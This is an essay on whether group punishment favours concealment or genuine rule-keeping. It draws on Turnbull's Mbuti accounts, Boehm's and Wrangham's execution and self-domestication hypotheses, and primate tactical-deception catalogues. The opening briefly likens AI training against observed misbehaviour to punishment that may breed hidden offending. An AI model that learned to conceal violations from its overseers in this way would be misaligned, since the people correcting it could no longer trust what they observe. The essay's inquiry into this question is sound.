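# Does social policing select for concealment and deception or for virtue?

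## What would it mean for policing to select for concealment?

Social policing means that the members of a group watch one another and penalise those they see breaking a rule. Penalties range from gossip and shaming to exclusion, fines and killing. Hunter-gatherer bands police without courts, modern states employ inspectors and police forces, and some animals punish each other too. Policing can make visible offences rarer, but it is less clear whether it favours members who would keep the rules anyway or members who break them where nobody is looking. Biologists, economists and criminologists have worked on versions of this question, and AI researchers now face one as well, because developers train their systems against the misbehaviour they can observe.

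In *The Forest People*, the anthropologist Colin Turnbull (1961) described an incident among the Mbuti, hunter-gatherers of the Ituri Forest in central Africa. Mbuti men hunt by stringing their nets together in a long semicircle, while the women and children drive animals towards them from about half a mile away. Everyone gets a share of the day's meat. One day Cephu, an older hunter who had caught nothing, slipped out of the line on the last drive and set his net in front of the others', where the first fleeing animals would run into it. The other hunters found him before he could pull back.

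That evening a youth refused him a chair and another man told him that animals lie on the ground. Cephu said that he had lost touch with the others and had put up his net where he happened to be when the beating began. Nobody believed him, so he added that he deserved a better place as the chief of his own band. A man named Manyalibo replied that he could then take his band and hunt elsewhere. This was a serious threat because Cephu's four or five families were too few to hunt efficiently alone. He apologised, still maintaining that it had been a mistake, and gave up the meat. His wife had already hidden some liver under the leaves of the roof, but the others found that too. Cephu tried to cry, and they laughed at him because the tears were forced. Later that night a kinsman brought him a pot of meat, and Cephu joined everyone else in singing.

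Turnbull thought it unlikely that Cephu would do the same thing again soon. He may well have been right, but Cephu might have stopped because he felt ashamed or because he decided the risk was too great, or he might only have learned to pull his net back sooner. The other hunters could not have told which of these was true at the next hunt. Turnbull had gone back to camp before the last drive and pieced the story together afterwards. He had never heard of a hunter doing this before, but he would only have heard about those who failed to get back in time.

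Turnbull was also an admiring witness who, according to Science News' *The Forager King*, saw in the Mbuti the best features of humanity. But his later book *Wayward Servants* lists 124 disputes in one camp in a year, over half of them about food, according to the website Peaceful Societies.

### Four courses of action

Someone tempted to break a rule can do one of four things:

- keep the rule from an inner motive, such as caring about the rule or about the people it protects;
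- keep the rule from fear of what others will do;
- break the rule openly;
- break the rule covertly.

Onlookers see a broken rule only when someone breaks it openly or, like Cephu, tries to hide the violation and fails. Punishing what they see therefore directly affects open violation and clumsy concealment. It affects other behavior only indirectly, by changing what people expect or want.

Suppose that in a camp of 100 people, 40 keep a rule from inner motive, 30 keep it from fear, 20 break it openly and 10 break it covertly. If the camp drives out the 20 open offenders, the share of covert offenders rises from 10 to 12.5 per cent, and the share of people with an inner motive rises from 40 to 50 per cent. There are still four people with an inner motive for every covert offender, so expulsion by itself has not favoured either group over the other. Concealment could gain on virtue if open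 offenders took to hiding instead of leaving. If ten of the 20 did so and the other ten obeyed out of fear, the camp would have no visible offences and twice as many hidden offenders. Covert offenders might also do better than honest people because they keep the spoils and escape punishment. Virtue gains if hiding fails often enough or becomes too burdensome, or if punishment somehow gives people an inner motive they lacked.

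Concealment here means anything someone does or gives up so that others are less likely to detect a violation. Cephu's detour through the forest counts, and so does his wife's hiding of the liver. Hiding something does not count if there is no violation to cover up. Earlier the same day, another hunter's mother had covered a freshly killed animal with leaves when Cephu eyed it, but she did this to avoid an argument, and nothing in Turnbull's account suggests that she had broken a rule.

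Tactical deception is a different idea, from the study of primates. In *Tactical deception in primates*, Whiten and Byrne (1988) used the term for an animal's use of an "honest" act from its normal repertoire in a different context to mislead familiar individuals. The deceiver gains because the other animal is likely to misread the act. Cephu's forced crying fits this description quite well, although it concealed nothing, since everyone knew what he had done. The liver is the opposite case, because it involved concealment but no misleading use of a normal act.

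Neither concealment nor deception requires a plan. *Catch me if you can* (2024), a study of wild mice, describes four levels of deception distinguished by the psychologist Robert Mitchell. At the first level, the deceiver has no choice. The beetle daisy, for example, grows spots that look like female bee flies, and the males that come to mate carry its pollen. The second level consists of fixed reactions to a particular trigger, such as a mouse freezing at the smell of a predator. The third is deceptive behaviour that an animal has learned because it worked, without any intention to deceive, and the fourth is intentional deception. Policing could in principle favour any of the four, so evidence that offenders have become harder to catch does not by itself show that they intend to deceive.

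Virtue is the hardest of these terms to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003) describes a virtue as a deeply entrenched disposition to notice, feel, choose and act in certain ways, and to accept certain considerations as reasons. By that definition, a trader who deals fairly only because he fears exposure is not acting as an honest person does, however many fair deals he makes. The entry also warns against crediting someone with a virtue because of one act, or even a series of similar acts, without knowing the person's reasons.

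The question about policing needs only a thinner notion of virtue, a disposition to keep a rule regardless of the chance of being caught. This includes people Aristotle would have called merely continent, who want to cheat but resist the desire. The rule also need not be a good one. A group could breed or train sincere devotion to a cruel rule, and that devotion would count as virtue in this sense.

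### Gross and subtle cheating

The biologist Robert Trivers drew a related distinction in *The Evolution of Reciprocal Altruism* (1971), a paper on how natural selection could favour helping individuals who are not relatives. A gross cheater accepts help and gives nothing in return, so the partner loses from the relationship and does best to end it quickly. A subtle cheater reciprocates, but always gives a little less than the partner would have given if their positions were reversed. The partner still gains, though less than from a fair exchange, and so may lose by leaving. The shortfall is also hard to establish. Two people may exchange thousands of favours over a lifetime, which differ in kind and in how much they demand of each person, and telling small-scale cheating from chance requires tracking them in great detail.

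Trivers classified cheats by how much they hold back, which is not quite the same as whether they hide it. Cephu hid a large offence, and plenty of people shirk a little in full view. Still, small-scale cheating and concealment tend to go together. Policing that drives out gross cheats may leave the subtle ones in place, since nobody can be sure that they have cheated. Trivers expected an arms race in which cheats would fake the feelings that hold friendships together, such as guilt and sympathy, and their partners would get better at spotting the fakes, which Cephu's audience was evidently good at.

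### Three processes called selection

The claim that policing "selects for" something can mean that genes change over generations, that practices spread through a culture, or that an individual learns. In *Selection by consequences*, the psychologist B. F. Skinner (1984) treated all three as forms of one kind of cause, in which the results of past behaviour determine later behaviour. He thought this kind of cause existed only in living things and the machines they make.

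Policing can change how common a gene is only if it changes how many offspring people leave and the punished disposition is partly heritable. Biologists call it social selection when the choices and sanctions of other group members determine who leaves more offspring. Cephu's humiliation hardly counts, because it probably had little effect on how many children he had. It lasted one evening, and he called himself one of the oldest hunters in the group.

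The case of Kelemoke, a youth from the same group, came closer. The camp found that he had been sleeping with his cousin, which the Mbuti regard as incest, and chased him into the forest. Turnbull's friend Kenge said that no group would take him in and that he would die there. Had Kenge been right, Kelemoke might have left no descendants. But the other youths secretly brought him food, he wandered back into camp three days later, and five years after that he had a wife and two children. In *The moral consequences of social selection*, the anthropologist Christopher Boehm (2014) writes that execution cuts off reproduction directly, whereas ostracism and shaming have weaker effects but happen much more often. Either way the process is slow. In the Smithsonian magazine interview *How Humans Became Moral Beings*, Boehm guessed that something as complex as a conscience took a few thousand generations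 to evolve.

Practices can spread much faster than genes, because people copy them. Kelemoke had kept the affair going for months, and Kenge said "he must have been very stupid to let himself be caught". If the other youths drew the same lesson, they learned discretion from the camp's punishment without any genetic change. Skinner held that a practice's effect on the group is what drives the evolution of culture. That seems too strong for tricks of evasion, which can spread because they benefit the people who copy them, even if the group is worse off.

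Individual learning is faster still. Pepei, a lazy bachelor in the same camp, took leaves from other people's huts at night to thatch his own. Food also disappeared, and he always said he had seen a dog steal it. Each time the story worked, he had more reason to use it again. Training an AI system with rewards and penalties most resembles this process, because it changes one system's behaviour through the consequences of that behaviour.

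Findings about one of these processes do not carry over to the others. The processes run on different timescales and can have opposite effects. For example, a tendency to feel shame might spread through a population over thousands of generations, while each person in it learns by the age of ten to misbehave where adults won't see. One process can also replace another. Skinner observed that a species which learns quickly has less need of inborn behaviour. If a thief can learn within a week to steal only at night, punishment exerts little selection on any inherited inclination to steal. So we cannot infer how prehistoric punishment affected the human genome from an experiment in which students cheat when left alone. Even with proof that humans evolved a milder temper, a regulator would not know whether a company will reform after a fine.

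### Three tests

Since onlookers cannot see motives, researchers need indirect ways to distinguish virtue from fear and fear from concealment.

One test is to compare how people behave when they believe others can see them with how they behave when they believe nobody can. The social psychologist Herbert Kelman (2006), in *Interests, Relationships, Identities*, describes an experiment of this type that he published in 1958. Black college freshmen in the United States heard one of four recorded interviews about an aspect of the Supreme Court's 1954 decision on school segregation. The speaker came across as powerful (in control of rewards and resources), attractive, credible, or none of these. The students then gave their opinions on three questionnaires. The speaker would see their answers to the first. He would not see the second, but he was on their minds as they answered it. For the third,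 he would not see their answers and was not on their minds. Students who had heard the powerful speaker shifted towards his view only when he would see their answers. Those who had heard the attractive speaker shifted whenever he was on their minds, and those who had heard the credible speaker shifted under all three conditions.

Kelman called the three responses compliance, identification and internalisation. In an earlier study of his, schoolchildren who were strongly instructed to support a given view of comic books, and assured of a reward for doing so, conformed more in their essays than children with a freer choice but changed their private opinions less. Both studies measured opinions, not offences, and neither involved punishment in the ordinary sense, so they illustrate the method better than they answer the question. Another weakness of the method is that people may believe in watchers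 whom no experimenter can remove. For example, Kenge was sure that either the forest or leprosy would kill Kelemoke.

To tell whether a higher penalty changes how often people offend or only how they do it, researchers need a count of offences that does not come from the people doing the punishing. If the Mbuti had doubled the punishment for theft and then noticed half as many thefts, Pepei might have been stealing half as much, or he might have been stealing just as much and convincing more people that the dog was responsible.

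A final test is whether good conduct outlasts the enforcement. Kelemoke never flirted with his cousin again in the five years that Turnbull reports on, which is encouraging, but the camp still disapproved of incest, so the threat remained throughout. Pepei's case is even harder to interpret. After an old woman caught him with his hand on her cooking pot, the youths whipped him with thorny branches, and soon afterwards everyone began giving him food so that he would not have to steal. If he did stop, the meals may have helped as much as the whipping. Kelman's middle category also complicates this test, because someone who follows a rule out of attachment to a group may do so unwatched for years and then abandon it after leaving.

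### The rival answers

Boehm argues that when bands punished bullies and cheats collectively, they favoured the evolution of altruism. He also holds, following the biologist Richard Alexander, that the resulting conscience inclines people to cheat a little when they benefit from it, so on his account policing selects partly for virtue and partly for concealment. Goodman (2023), in *The problem of opportunity*, replies to such theories that punishment removes overt free riders, and that the remaining cooperation may last only because other free riders have had no chance to defect. *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception*, a modelling and comparative study of primates, concludes that when animals cooperate only with cooperators, selection can favour investment in deceiving them, provided that deception works less well as it becomes more common. On the self-domestication view,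 early human groups selected mainly against reactive aggression, meaning impulsive and angry violence, so the survivors were calmer but not necessarily more honest. Policing may also have no general tendency, with the outcome depending on how much the punishers can see and on what someone who gives up cheating can gain from an honest life.

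## Did human groups kill off their bullies, and what temperament was left?

A man who loses his temper is usually easier to identify than one who plans an attack, because the planner can wait until nobody is looking. If early human groups killed the violent men they could identify, they may have made hot tempers rarer without making people less capable of planned violence. This is roughly what the self-domestication hypothesis proposes. Self-domestication means evolving a milder temper without being bred for it by another species.

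### Two kinds of aggression

Reactive aggression is an impulsive response to a threat or provocation. Proactive aggression is planned, serves a goal and usually happens when the attacker faces little risk. In The Ecologist's *The evolution of human aggression*, the Harvard anthropologist Richard Wrangham explains that animals use reactive aggression mainly in defence, for example against a rival for food or status, and proactive aggression to get something they want, such as a resource that another animal is blocking.

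The two kinds of aggression also differ physiologically. Belfry and Kolla (2021), in *Cold-Blooded and on Purpose*, reviewed 74 studies and found that proactive aggression is fairly consistently linked to a low resting heart rate, whereas reactive aggression comes with high arousal. They also describe an early brain-scanning study that compared healthy people with murderers who had killed either in the heat of emotion or in a predatory way. Both groups of murderers had unusually high activity in deeper regions on the right side of the brain. Only the emotional killers also had low activity in the lateral prefrontal cortex, which may mean they had less control over their impulses.

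Wrangham told the Harvard Gazette (2019) that reactive and proactive aggression involve the same parts of the brain but different wiring between them, so natural selection can change one without changing the other. He gave the example of rats, which people can breed to be more proactively and less reactively aggressive at the same time.

The evidence from children is less clear-cut, because proactive and reactive aggression share much of their genetic basis. In *Heterogeneity in the development of proactive and reactive aggression in childhood*, Paquin, Lacourse and colleagues (2017) studied 555 pairs of twins in Quebec, whose teachers rated their aggression at five ages between six and 12. Identical twins share all their genes and fraternal twins about half, so researchers can compare how alike the two sorts of pair are to estimate how much of the variation is genetic. Genetic influences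 common to both kinds of aggression accounted for 64 per cent of the variation in the children's starting levels, and a separate set accounted for another 17 per cent in reactive aggression. Paquin and colleagues also cite a study of six-year-olds in which genes explained 41 per cent of the variation in proactive aggression and 39 per cent in reactive aggression. The genetic correlation between the two was about 0.87, where 1 would mean complete overlap. The two are therefore partly separable, but selection against one would probably reduce the other as well.

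Humans are less prone to reactive aggression than chimpanzees but, like chimpanzees and unlike bonobos, have a high propensity for proactive aggression, according to *Two types of aggression in human evolution* (Wrangham, 2018). *Hypotheses for the Evolution of Reduced Reactive Aggression* (Wrangham, 2019) estimates that aggressive conflicts within human groups are 100 to 1,000 times less frequent than among wild chimpanzees and bonobos. Yet humans also plan murders and wars. Wrangham calls this combination the goodness paradox.

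### The execution hypothesis

Wrangham's explanation builds on Boehm's account of how hunter-gatherers deal with bullies. It starts with the ancestors of *Homo sapiens* more than 300,000 years ago, who he assumes had the hierarchy typical of primates that live in groups with several males and females. The top-ranking, or alpha, male won his position by beating the others one at a time and kept it by reacting violently to challengers. He fathered more offspring than his rivals, so a quick temper helped males reproduce.

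Several weaker males could have killed the alpha together, but whoever attacked first took a serious risk unless he knew that the others would join in. Language removed much of that risk. One man could tell another that he wanted the alpha dead, find out whether the other man agreed, and arrange a time and place. They could then attack when their victim had almost no chance of fighting back. In *Targeted conspiratorial killing, human self-domestication and the evolution of groupishness*, Wrangham argues that no other vertebrate can do this. He adds that killing a bully may be safer than punishing him more mildly, since a dead man cannot take revenge.

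If groups killed their bullies generation after generation, men who flew into rages would have left fewer descendants. The killers' own aggression was planned, or "proactive", so the executions did not select against it. Wrangham uses this distinction to explain how capital punishment, though itself violent, could have made humans less violent.

A coalition that could kill the strongest man in the camp could kill anyone else, so selfish people and nonconformists were also in danger. Wrangham thinks this favoured people who cooperated and cared about their reputations. Calmer people would also have found it easier to talk and plan together, which would have made later executions easier to organise.

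One weak point in Wrangham's solution is the assumption that bullies are reactive aggressors. The scale that the Quebec teachers used counts threatening, bullying and using force to dominate others as *proactive* aggression, and striking back when teased as reactive. A despot who intimidated people methodically would surely have been as unpopular as an irritable one, so killing bullies could have reduced both kinds of aggression. Wrangham accepts that his solution works only to the extent that the people executed had committed reactive offences, which he says reports of executions often suggest.

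Wrangham also concedes that theorists had not worked out when subordinates gain by killing an alpha. They might lose, for instance, if the alpha contributed a lot to the group's joint efforts. He assumes that they gain whenever they can kill a selfish alpha at little risk to themselves and before he can gather allies.

### Chimpanzee gangs

Chimpanzees gang up on members of their own groups too, so the hypothesis has to explain why they are still so aggressive. Boehm collected 13 severe attacks by chimpanzees on adult males of their own communities and concluded that chimpanzees single out bullies much as humans do. Wrangham reviewed the same cases and disagreed. Alpha males were among the attackers six times and among the victims only three times. When observers could identify the leader of an attack, he was always the alpha afterwards. The gangs were helping domineering males gain or keep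 power.

The killing of Pimu, an alpha male chimpanzee at Mahale in Tanzania, showed little sign of planning. In October 2011 he was grooming with a rival called Primus when he bit Primus on the hand for no obvious reason. Primus bit him in the face, and they fought while two other males tried to separate them. Nine minutes after the fight began, Primus had gone and Pimu was wounded. Four more males then arrived and attacked Pimu on and off for over two hours, although two others tried to defend him. Pimu died, and Alofu, who had led the attack, became the alpha.

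Chimpanzees come closer to planning when they raid a neighbouring community. They stop to listen, stalk their victim silently and attack as soon as they reach him. Wrangham's explanation for the difference is that raiders can attack any stranger, while attackers within a community would first have to agree on whom to kill and who was on their side, and chimpanzees have no way of telling each other this. Hunter-gatherers often choose an executioner in advance, typically one of the victim's relatives, who kills him in an ambush. A man who killed without the others' agreement would risk being seen as a danger himself.

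Thirteen attacks are not many, and in three of them observers saw only the aftermath. Still, they fit Wrangham's account better than Boehm's.

### Skulls, faces and bonobos

Fossils don't preserve temperament, so the case for self-domestication rests largely on bones. Archaeologists recognise domesticated animals by their lighter bodies, shorter faces with smaller teeth, smaller differences between the sexes, and smaller brains. *Homo sapiens* has all of these traits compared with earlier humans. The oldest known fossils of our lineage, from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco, are about 315,000 years old and already have short faces, small teeth and reduced brow ridges. The brain shrank only in the last 30,000 years or so, and some researchers question the significance of that change.

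Breeding experiments link such traits to temper. The Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred foxes and mink purely for docility, and they developed other features of domesticated animals. One proposed reason involves the neural crest, a group of cells in the embryo that help form both the face and the adrenal system, which affects how an animal responds to stress. An animal may be calmer and have a shorter face if it has fewer of these cells or if they move more slowly. Wrangham cites genetic work suggesting that these cells form and migrate more slowly in *Homo sapiens* than they did in Neanderthals.

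Some biologists doubt that the "domestication syndrome" exists. McCall (2025), in *Hominin Population Structure, Mating Systems, and Intrasexual Competition*, summarises a 2020 critique by Lord and colleagues, who argued that the syndrome is so vague and variable that there is little reason to believe in it. Wrangham replies that the traits only have to occur together with some regularity, not in every species. But he accepts that the human traits could be separate adaptations unrelated to aggression, in which case we can infer little about temper from the skeleton.

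An argument from narrow faces has also been challenged. Human faces have become narrower over time, and Wrangham took this as a sign of docility, partly because men with narrower faces today tend to be less reactively aggressive. Research on this subject often uses the ratio of face width to height, but Petrova (2026), in *A popular facial metric for predicting male aggression fails a major test*, reports a new evaluation in which this ratio did not differ between men and women, which makes it a doubtful marker of male aggression.

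A study that Wrangham cites found injuries on about 5 per cent of skulls in both Neanderthals and early modern humans, so injury rates don't show that either group was more violent. It is also hard to tell a blow received in a fight from a hunting accident.

Bonobos are the best-studied case of possible self-domestication in the wild. They have shorter faces and smaller teeth than chimpanzees, and females band together against aggressive males, who may have had fewer offspring as a result. But in 2024 Mouginot and colleagues reported frequent aggression by male bonobos. *Chimpanzees are not more aggressive than bonobos but target sexes differently* (Bryon, Roth and colleagues, 2026) bases its conclusion on a comparison of 13 groups of bonobos with nine groups of chimpanzees in zoos. If bonobos are not much calmer than chimpanzees, a calmer temper cannot explain their small faces, and human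 self-domestication loses its closest parallel. Humans still differ far more in aggression from both apes, though, and these findings do little to change that.

### Whom did foragers execute?

The hypothesis also requires that groups executed mainly bullies. Boehm surveyed 50 foraging societies of a type that was probably common in the late Pleistocene, the period before farming. He found accounts of capital punishment for 24 of them, which he sorted into 45 reports by type of offence.

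| Offence | Reports |
|---|---|
| Intimidation: malicious sorcery | 11 |
| Intimidation: repeated murder | 5 |
| Intimidation: other tyrannical behaviour | 3 |
| Intimidation: psychotic aggression | 2 |
| Incest, adultery or premarital sex | 6 |
| Breaking a taboo and so endangering the group | 5 |
| Theft, or cheating when sharing meat | 2 |
| Betrayal to outsiders, or other serious offences | 4 |
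| Not specified | 7 |

Intimidation accounts for 21 of the 45 reports, while theft and cheating account for one each. Cephu cheated over meat too, and his only punishment was ridicule and the loss of his catch. Boehm also looked at lesser punishments in ten of the societies. All ten punished theft, but only about half punished lying or cheating. People mostly dealt with cheats by avoiding them.

So the sanction that most affected reproduction fell mainly on people who dominated others, and seldom on those who quietly took advantage of them. The survey doesn't show why. Foragers may have considered cheating less serious or caught fewer cheats.

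Open domination does not explain all of these executions, however, because 11 of the 21 reports concern sorcery. A sorcerer supposedly does harm in secret, and people can accuse someone who has never hit anybody. The other ten reports concern intimidation, still five times as many as for theft and cheating. Fear of a sorcery accusation may have given people a reason to hide their grudges, which is different from having a mild temper.

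The record is also thin. Boehm points out that it covers only about a century and that ethnographies are never complete. He predicts that a 10,000-year record would include executions of bullies in every society of mobile hunter-gatherers, but nobody can check this. Wrangham notes that the practice tended to disappear very quickly. Researchers do not know how often it happened even in the societies that had it.

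A more basic objection is that small societies hardly ever punish anyone collectively. On this view, hunter-gatherers usually handle their own quarrels, more often by avoidance than by punishment, and the collective punishment whose origin Boehm explains never existed. Singh and Garfield (2022), in *Evidence for third-party mediation but not punishment in Mentawai justice*, examined 444 transgressions among the Mentawai, who grow crops in Indonesia, and found no case in which an uninvolved third party directly punished the offender. Most victims demanded payment, and nearly a fifth of transgressions led to no payment. Fitouchi and Singh, in *Punitive justice serves to restore reciprocal cooperation in three small-scale societies*, likewise found that third parties seldom punished. Among the Kiowa of North America, they did so for 6.6 per cent of offences.

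These findings weaken the claim about conformity more than the claim about temper. Groups could have executed a few extreme offenders while also using a system of compensation. Killing a violent man has the same effect on natural selection whether the whole camp does it or the brothers of someone he murdered. But Wrangham also holds that a united group could kill any nonconformist, and that people became more conformist as a result. If most offenders faced only a demand for payment from the person they had wronged, they had much less to fear.

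### How fast could executions change temper?

The breeder's equation gives a rough idea of how much killing the hypothesis needs:

R = h² × S

R is the change in a trait's average from one generation to the next. Heritability, h², is the share of the trait's variation that comes from genetic differences that parents pass on. S is the difference between the trait's average among those who become parents and its average across their whole generation.

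Suppose, for illustration, that aggression follows a bell curve, that the most aggressive 2 per cent of men die before they have children, and that heritability is 0.4, about what the study of six-year-olds found. Those men are on average 2.42 standard deviations above the mean, and removing them lowers the men's average by about 0.05 standard deviations. Women provide half of the next generation's genes, and none are removed in this example, so S for all parents is about 0.025. Multiplying by 0.4 gives a fall of 0.01 standard deviations per generation. At that rate, the average would fall by one standard deviation in 100 generations, or 2,500 years. Wrangham thinks selection has lasted at least 12,000 generations.

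If groups catch only a tenth of these men, the average falls by about 0.001 standard deviations per generation, a tenth as fast, and takes about 1,000 generations to fall by a full standard deviation. That is still far fewer than 12,000, so the hypothesis can hold even if executions were rare.

This calculation assumes that men escape execution by luck. If they escape because they hide their violence better than others do, and that skill is heritable, then the executions also select for concealment.

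The equation is not reliable over very long periods. Repeating the first calculation 12,000 times would lower the average by an absurd 120 standard deviations. Selection uses up some of the genetic variation, and groups presumably kill men who exceed a tolerable level of violence rather than a fixed percentage of men in each generation. Once the average had fallen by one standard deviation, only about one man in 900 would still exceed the original threshold, and further change would be about 13 times slower. Executions might therefore get rid of extreme bullies fairly quickly but do little to change the temper of everyone else.

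The same arithmetic makes it harder to argue that planned, or proactive, aggression escaped selection. With a genetic correlation of 0.87 and similar heritabilities, a fall of 0.01 standard deviations in reactive aggression would bring a fall of almost 0.009 in proactive aggression, unless planners gained something that made up for it, perhaps by removing rivals. Different brain wiring for the two kinds of aggression is therefore not enough on its own to keep planned aggression high, although the correlation comes from teachers' ratings of modern children and may have been quite different in the Pleistocene.

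### Rival explanations

McCall doubts the timing of Wrangham's account. Researchers disagree about whether language appeared early in the history of the genus *Homo* or as late as 50,000 years ago. Neanderthals had brains about as large as ours and made beads, so they may well have been able to talk and conspire. Yet they still had heavy faces. Human skulls also kept getting lighter long after everyone could speak.

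His alternative explanation is population density. In data on hunter-gatherers, he found much less polygamy where people lived closer together. When fewer men have several wives, young men have less reason to fight over partners, so growing populations could have made aggression less useful even without executions. This evidence is indirect, since he measured marriage patterns rather than temperament. Wrangham also cites genetic evidence that the human population was shrinking for much of the last 200,000 years.

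Other researchers have suggested that women chose gentler men, or that people preferred to hunt with unaggressive partners. Wrangham replies to both that before males became calmer, a strong, violent male could have taken food and forced females to mate regardless of anyone's preferences, as male chimpanzees and baboons do. He argues that something first had to restrain such a male physically. Petrova (2026), in *Survival of the wittiest*, reports a newer theory in which clever language let early humans compete verbally instead of fighting. This theory does not require anyone to be killed, and it would favour quick wit at least as much as a mild temper.

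The rival explanation that matters most for concealment is self-control. Shilton, Breski and colleagues (2020), in *Human Social Evolution*, argue that humans evolved to control their emotions flexibly with the help of those around them, and that they resemble other social mammals more than domesticated ones. On this view, people still feel anger but can hold it back. Wrangham objects that self-control alone would not have brought down an alpha male, who could have had plenty of self-control and still gained by attacking challengers. This is a good objection to self-control as the original cause, but executions could still have favoured self-control once they had begun.

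Boehm writes that a man prone to bullying who could control himself would have done much better than a similar man who could not. The self-controlled man still wants to dominate others, but he can wait. *Honor in the Wild*, a paper on violence and social order, links the evolution of self-control to a greater capacity for proactive aggression. A docile man and a self-controlled one would behave alike in front of the camp, but only the self-controlled one would be dangerous to an enemy he met alone in the forest.

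## How much do apes and monkeys deceive each other?

A bully who is violent only in the forest, out of the camp's sight, has to know when others can see him. Monkeys and apes face a similar problem when a stronger animal keeps them from food or a mate. Primatologists have many anecdotes about how they solve it, which became part of a larger debate about why primates are intelligent.

### The Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis

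Until the 1980s, most researchers assumed that intelligence evolved to solve physical problems such as finding food, and that complex societies were a by-product. Alison Jolly (1966) was one of the few who disagreed. She studied lemurs, which handle objects clumsily but have a rich social life, and suggested that living in complex societies might have produced general intelligence. The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey (1976) knew how well captive monkeys coped with experimenters' gadgets, but found nothing as demanding in their natural environment. He concluded that the hardest part of a monkey's life was dealing with other monkeys. Frans de Waal (1982) then used quotations from Machiavelli to explain how chimpanzees chose their allies. Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten reprinted the early papers alongside new studies in a 1988 book, *Machiavellian Intelligence*, which gave the hypothesis its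 name.

The Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis is that intelligence evolved in large part because living in a group is difficult. Animals can use that intelligence to cooperate as well as to deceive. Monkeys groom unrelated animals that later help them in fights, for example, and when a quarrel disrupts an important friendship, one of the two soon approaches the other in a friendly way. Hopper, van de Waal and Caldwell (2018), in *Celebrating the Continued Importance of "Machiavellian Intelligence" Thirty Years On*, separate three versions of the claim. Social animals may have evolved mental adaptations for living in their groups, or social complexity may select for general intelligence, or it may select for social skill in particular. Researchers have mostly tested the second version.

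Byrne complains in *Machiavellian Intelligence retrospective* (2018) that people have often misread the hypothesis. Some confuse it with Machiavellianism, a human personality trait that involves setting aside ordinary morality to manipulate people. The hypothesis holds that social skill ultimately benefits the animal or its relatives. It isn't about morality, and an animal can gain by being helpful as well as by cheating. Byrne and Whiten partly invited the confusion by calling deception "a particularly sensitive yardstick" of this kind of intelligence. Even if the hypothesis is true, it gives no reason to expect that group life made primates more dishonest overall.

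### Collecting the stories

Deception is probably rare among animals that know each other, because a false alarm soon stops working on the same victim. Any one researcher therefore sees only a few cases and hesitates to publish them, so Whiten and Byrne sent a questionnaire to 115 primatologists. *Tactical deception in primates* catalogues all 75 records they received, along with some from published work, and sorts them into 13 kinds of deception.

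In one record, Hans Kummer watched a female hamadryas baboon spend 20 minutes shifting about two metres, without getting up, to a place behind a rock half a metre high. There she began to groom a young male, which the group's leader often did not tolerate. From where he was resting, the leader could see her back and the top of her head, but not her hands or the young male. Kummer could see it all because he was on a cliff above them, and he noticed her only because she was moving so slowly.

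Byrne and Whiten had seen a different trick among chacma baboons. A juvenile approached an adult female who was feeding on a patch of loosened turf and screamed, although she had not threatened it. The group's only adult male ran over, she retreated, and the juvenile ate. It did the same thing two minutes later and again five minutes after that. The third time, the male chased her for 20 metres and lunged as if to bite her.

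The female behind the rock was hiding something the leader might have punished. The juvenile, which had nothing to hide, got its food by making what amounts to a false accusation. This worked only because the male was willing to defend youngsters. Policing can therefore help deceivers as well as hinder them.

The catalogue gives only a rough idea of how often this happens. Robin Dunbar recalled perhaps five or six occasions on which geladas had mated or groomed unusually quietly, apparently to avoid the attention of other males. Yukimaru Sugiyama reported a Japanese macaque that distracted an approaching superior by attacking a nearby female, a type of behaviour he had seen more than 50 times in 27 years. But such counts include only what people noticed. Kummer might well have missed his baboon if he had been standing on level ground, and researchers are presumably least likely to record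 the best deceivers.

Victims also learn to be wary. Puist, a female chimpanzee studied by de Waal, would hold out her hand to an opponent as if to make up after a fight, and then grab her. Low-ranking apes began to hesitate when Puist approached. In another case, a chimpanzee was alone at a feeding site when a box of bananas opened. When it saw a second chimpanzee arrive, it closed the box, sat down a few metres away and looked around as if nothing had happened. The newcomer left, hid behind a tree and watched until the first chimpanzee went back to the box, then took the bananas.

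### Brains and deception

*Cognitive Evolution in Primates*, a later paper that draws on a larger catalogue, adjusted for how much researchers had studied each group of species. Baboons and especially chimpanzees still had disproportionately many records of deception, while lemurs and their close relatives had none.

Byrne and Nadia Corp then compared the records with brain measurements in *Neocortex size predicts deception rate in primates* (2004). Their sample contained 18 species from all the major branches of the primates. After they controlled for how much each species had been studied, the volume of the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, was a good predictor of how much a species deceived. Neither the size of the rest of the brain nor group size had a significant effect.

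Byrne's explanation in the University of St Andrews' *Monkeying around* (2004) is that a deceiver has to learn quickly while keeping track of who is related to whom and who has recently fought. He thinks this rapid social learning depends mainly on the neocortex. The science writer Carl Zimmer points out in *Machiavellian Monkeys* (2004) that the result for group size suggests animals don't deceive more simply because a big group offers more chances. The result also counts slightly against the view that crowded societies push animals towards deceit.

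A correlation across 18 species cannot show whether the need to outwit companions enlarged the neocortex or species that already had a large neocortex found more ways to use it. The correlation also may not be robust. In *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception*, neocortex size had no significant effect once the analysis included how many ways a species cooperates.

### Can anecdotes be trusted?

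The psychologist Roger Thomas, in *Misdescription and misuse of anecdotes and mental state concepts*, argued that behavioural science should not accept anecdotes at all. In one of Whiten and Byrne's examples, a baboon fleeing from another stood and scanned the horizon, as if it had spotted a predator. Its pursuer stopped to look and never resumed the chase. Thomas replied that the baboon might have seen something the observers missed, or mistaken a rock for a predator, or that the two might have been playing follow-the-leader. He also objected to descriptions that assume what they are supposed to prove, such as saying that two chimpanzees were courting "surreptitiously", which presupposes that they were hiding something.

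Whiten and Byrne agreed that no single observation could be decisive. They also pointed out that observers rarely record how often an animal does the same thing innocently. One gorilla in the catalogue built six nests in about 40 minutes, each a little closer to an infant that interested her. This looked like a ruse, but she may usually have built six nests. Whiten and Byrne placed more trust in tricks that several people had seen independently. Some later fieldwork has produced repeated cases. For example, Hopper and colleagues cite reports that low-ranking wild capuchins give false alarm calls to scatter the others and get at their food. It would be surprising if all these reports were mistaken, so the catalogue is decent evidence that primates deceive each other, but it is much weaker evidence about which species do so most.

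One reason is that observation was uneven. The questionnaire went to 59 people who studied baboons, macaques and their close relatives but to only seven who studied lemurs and other prosimians. All the chimpanzee examples came from animals that were captive or fed by people, which made them easier to watch closely. Whiten and Byrne also wondered whether chimpanzee research attracts scientists who are keen to find cleverness. Byrne and Corp could correct for the amount of study, but they could hardly correct for that kind of bias.

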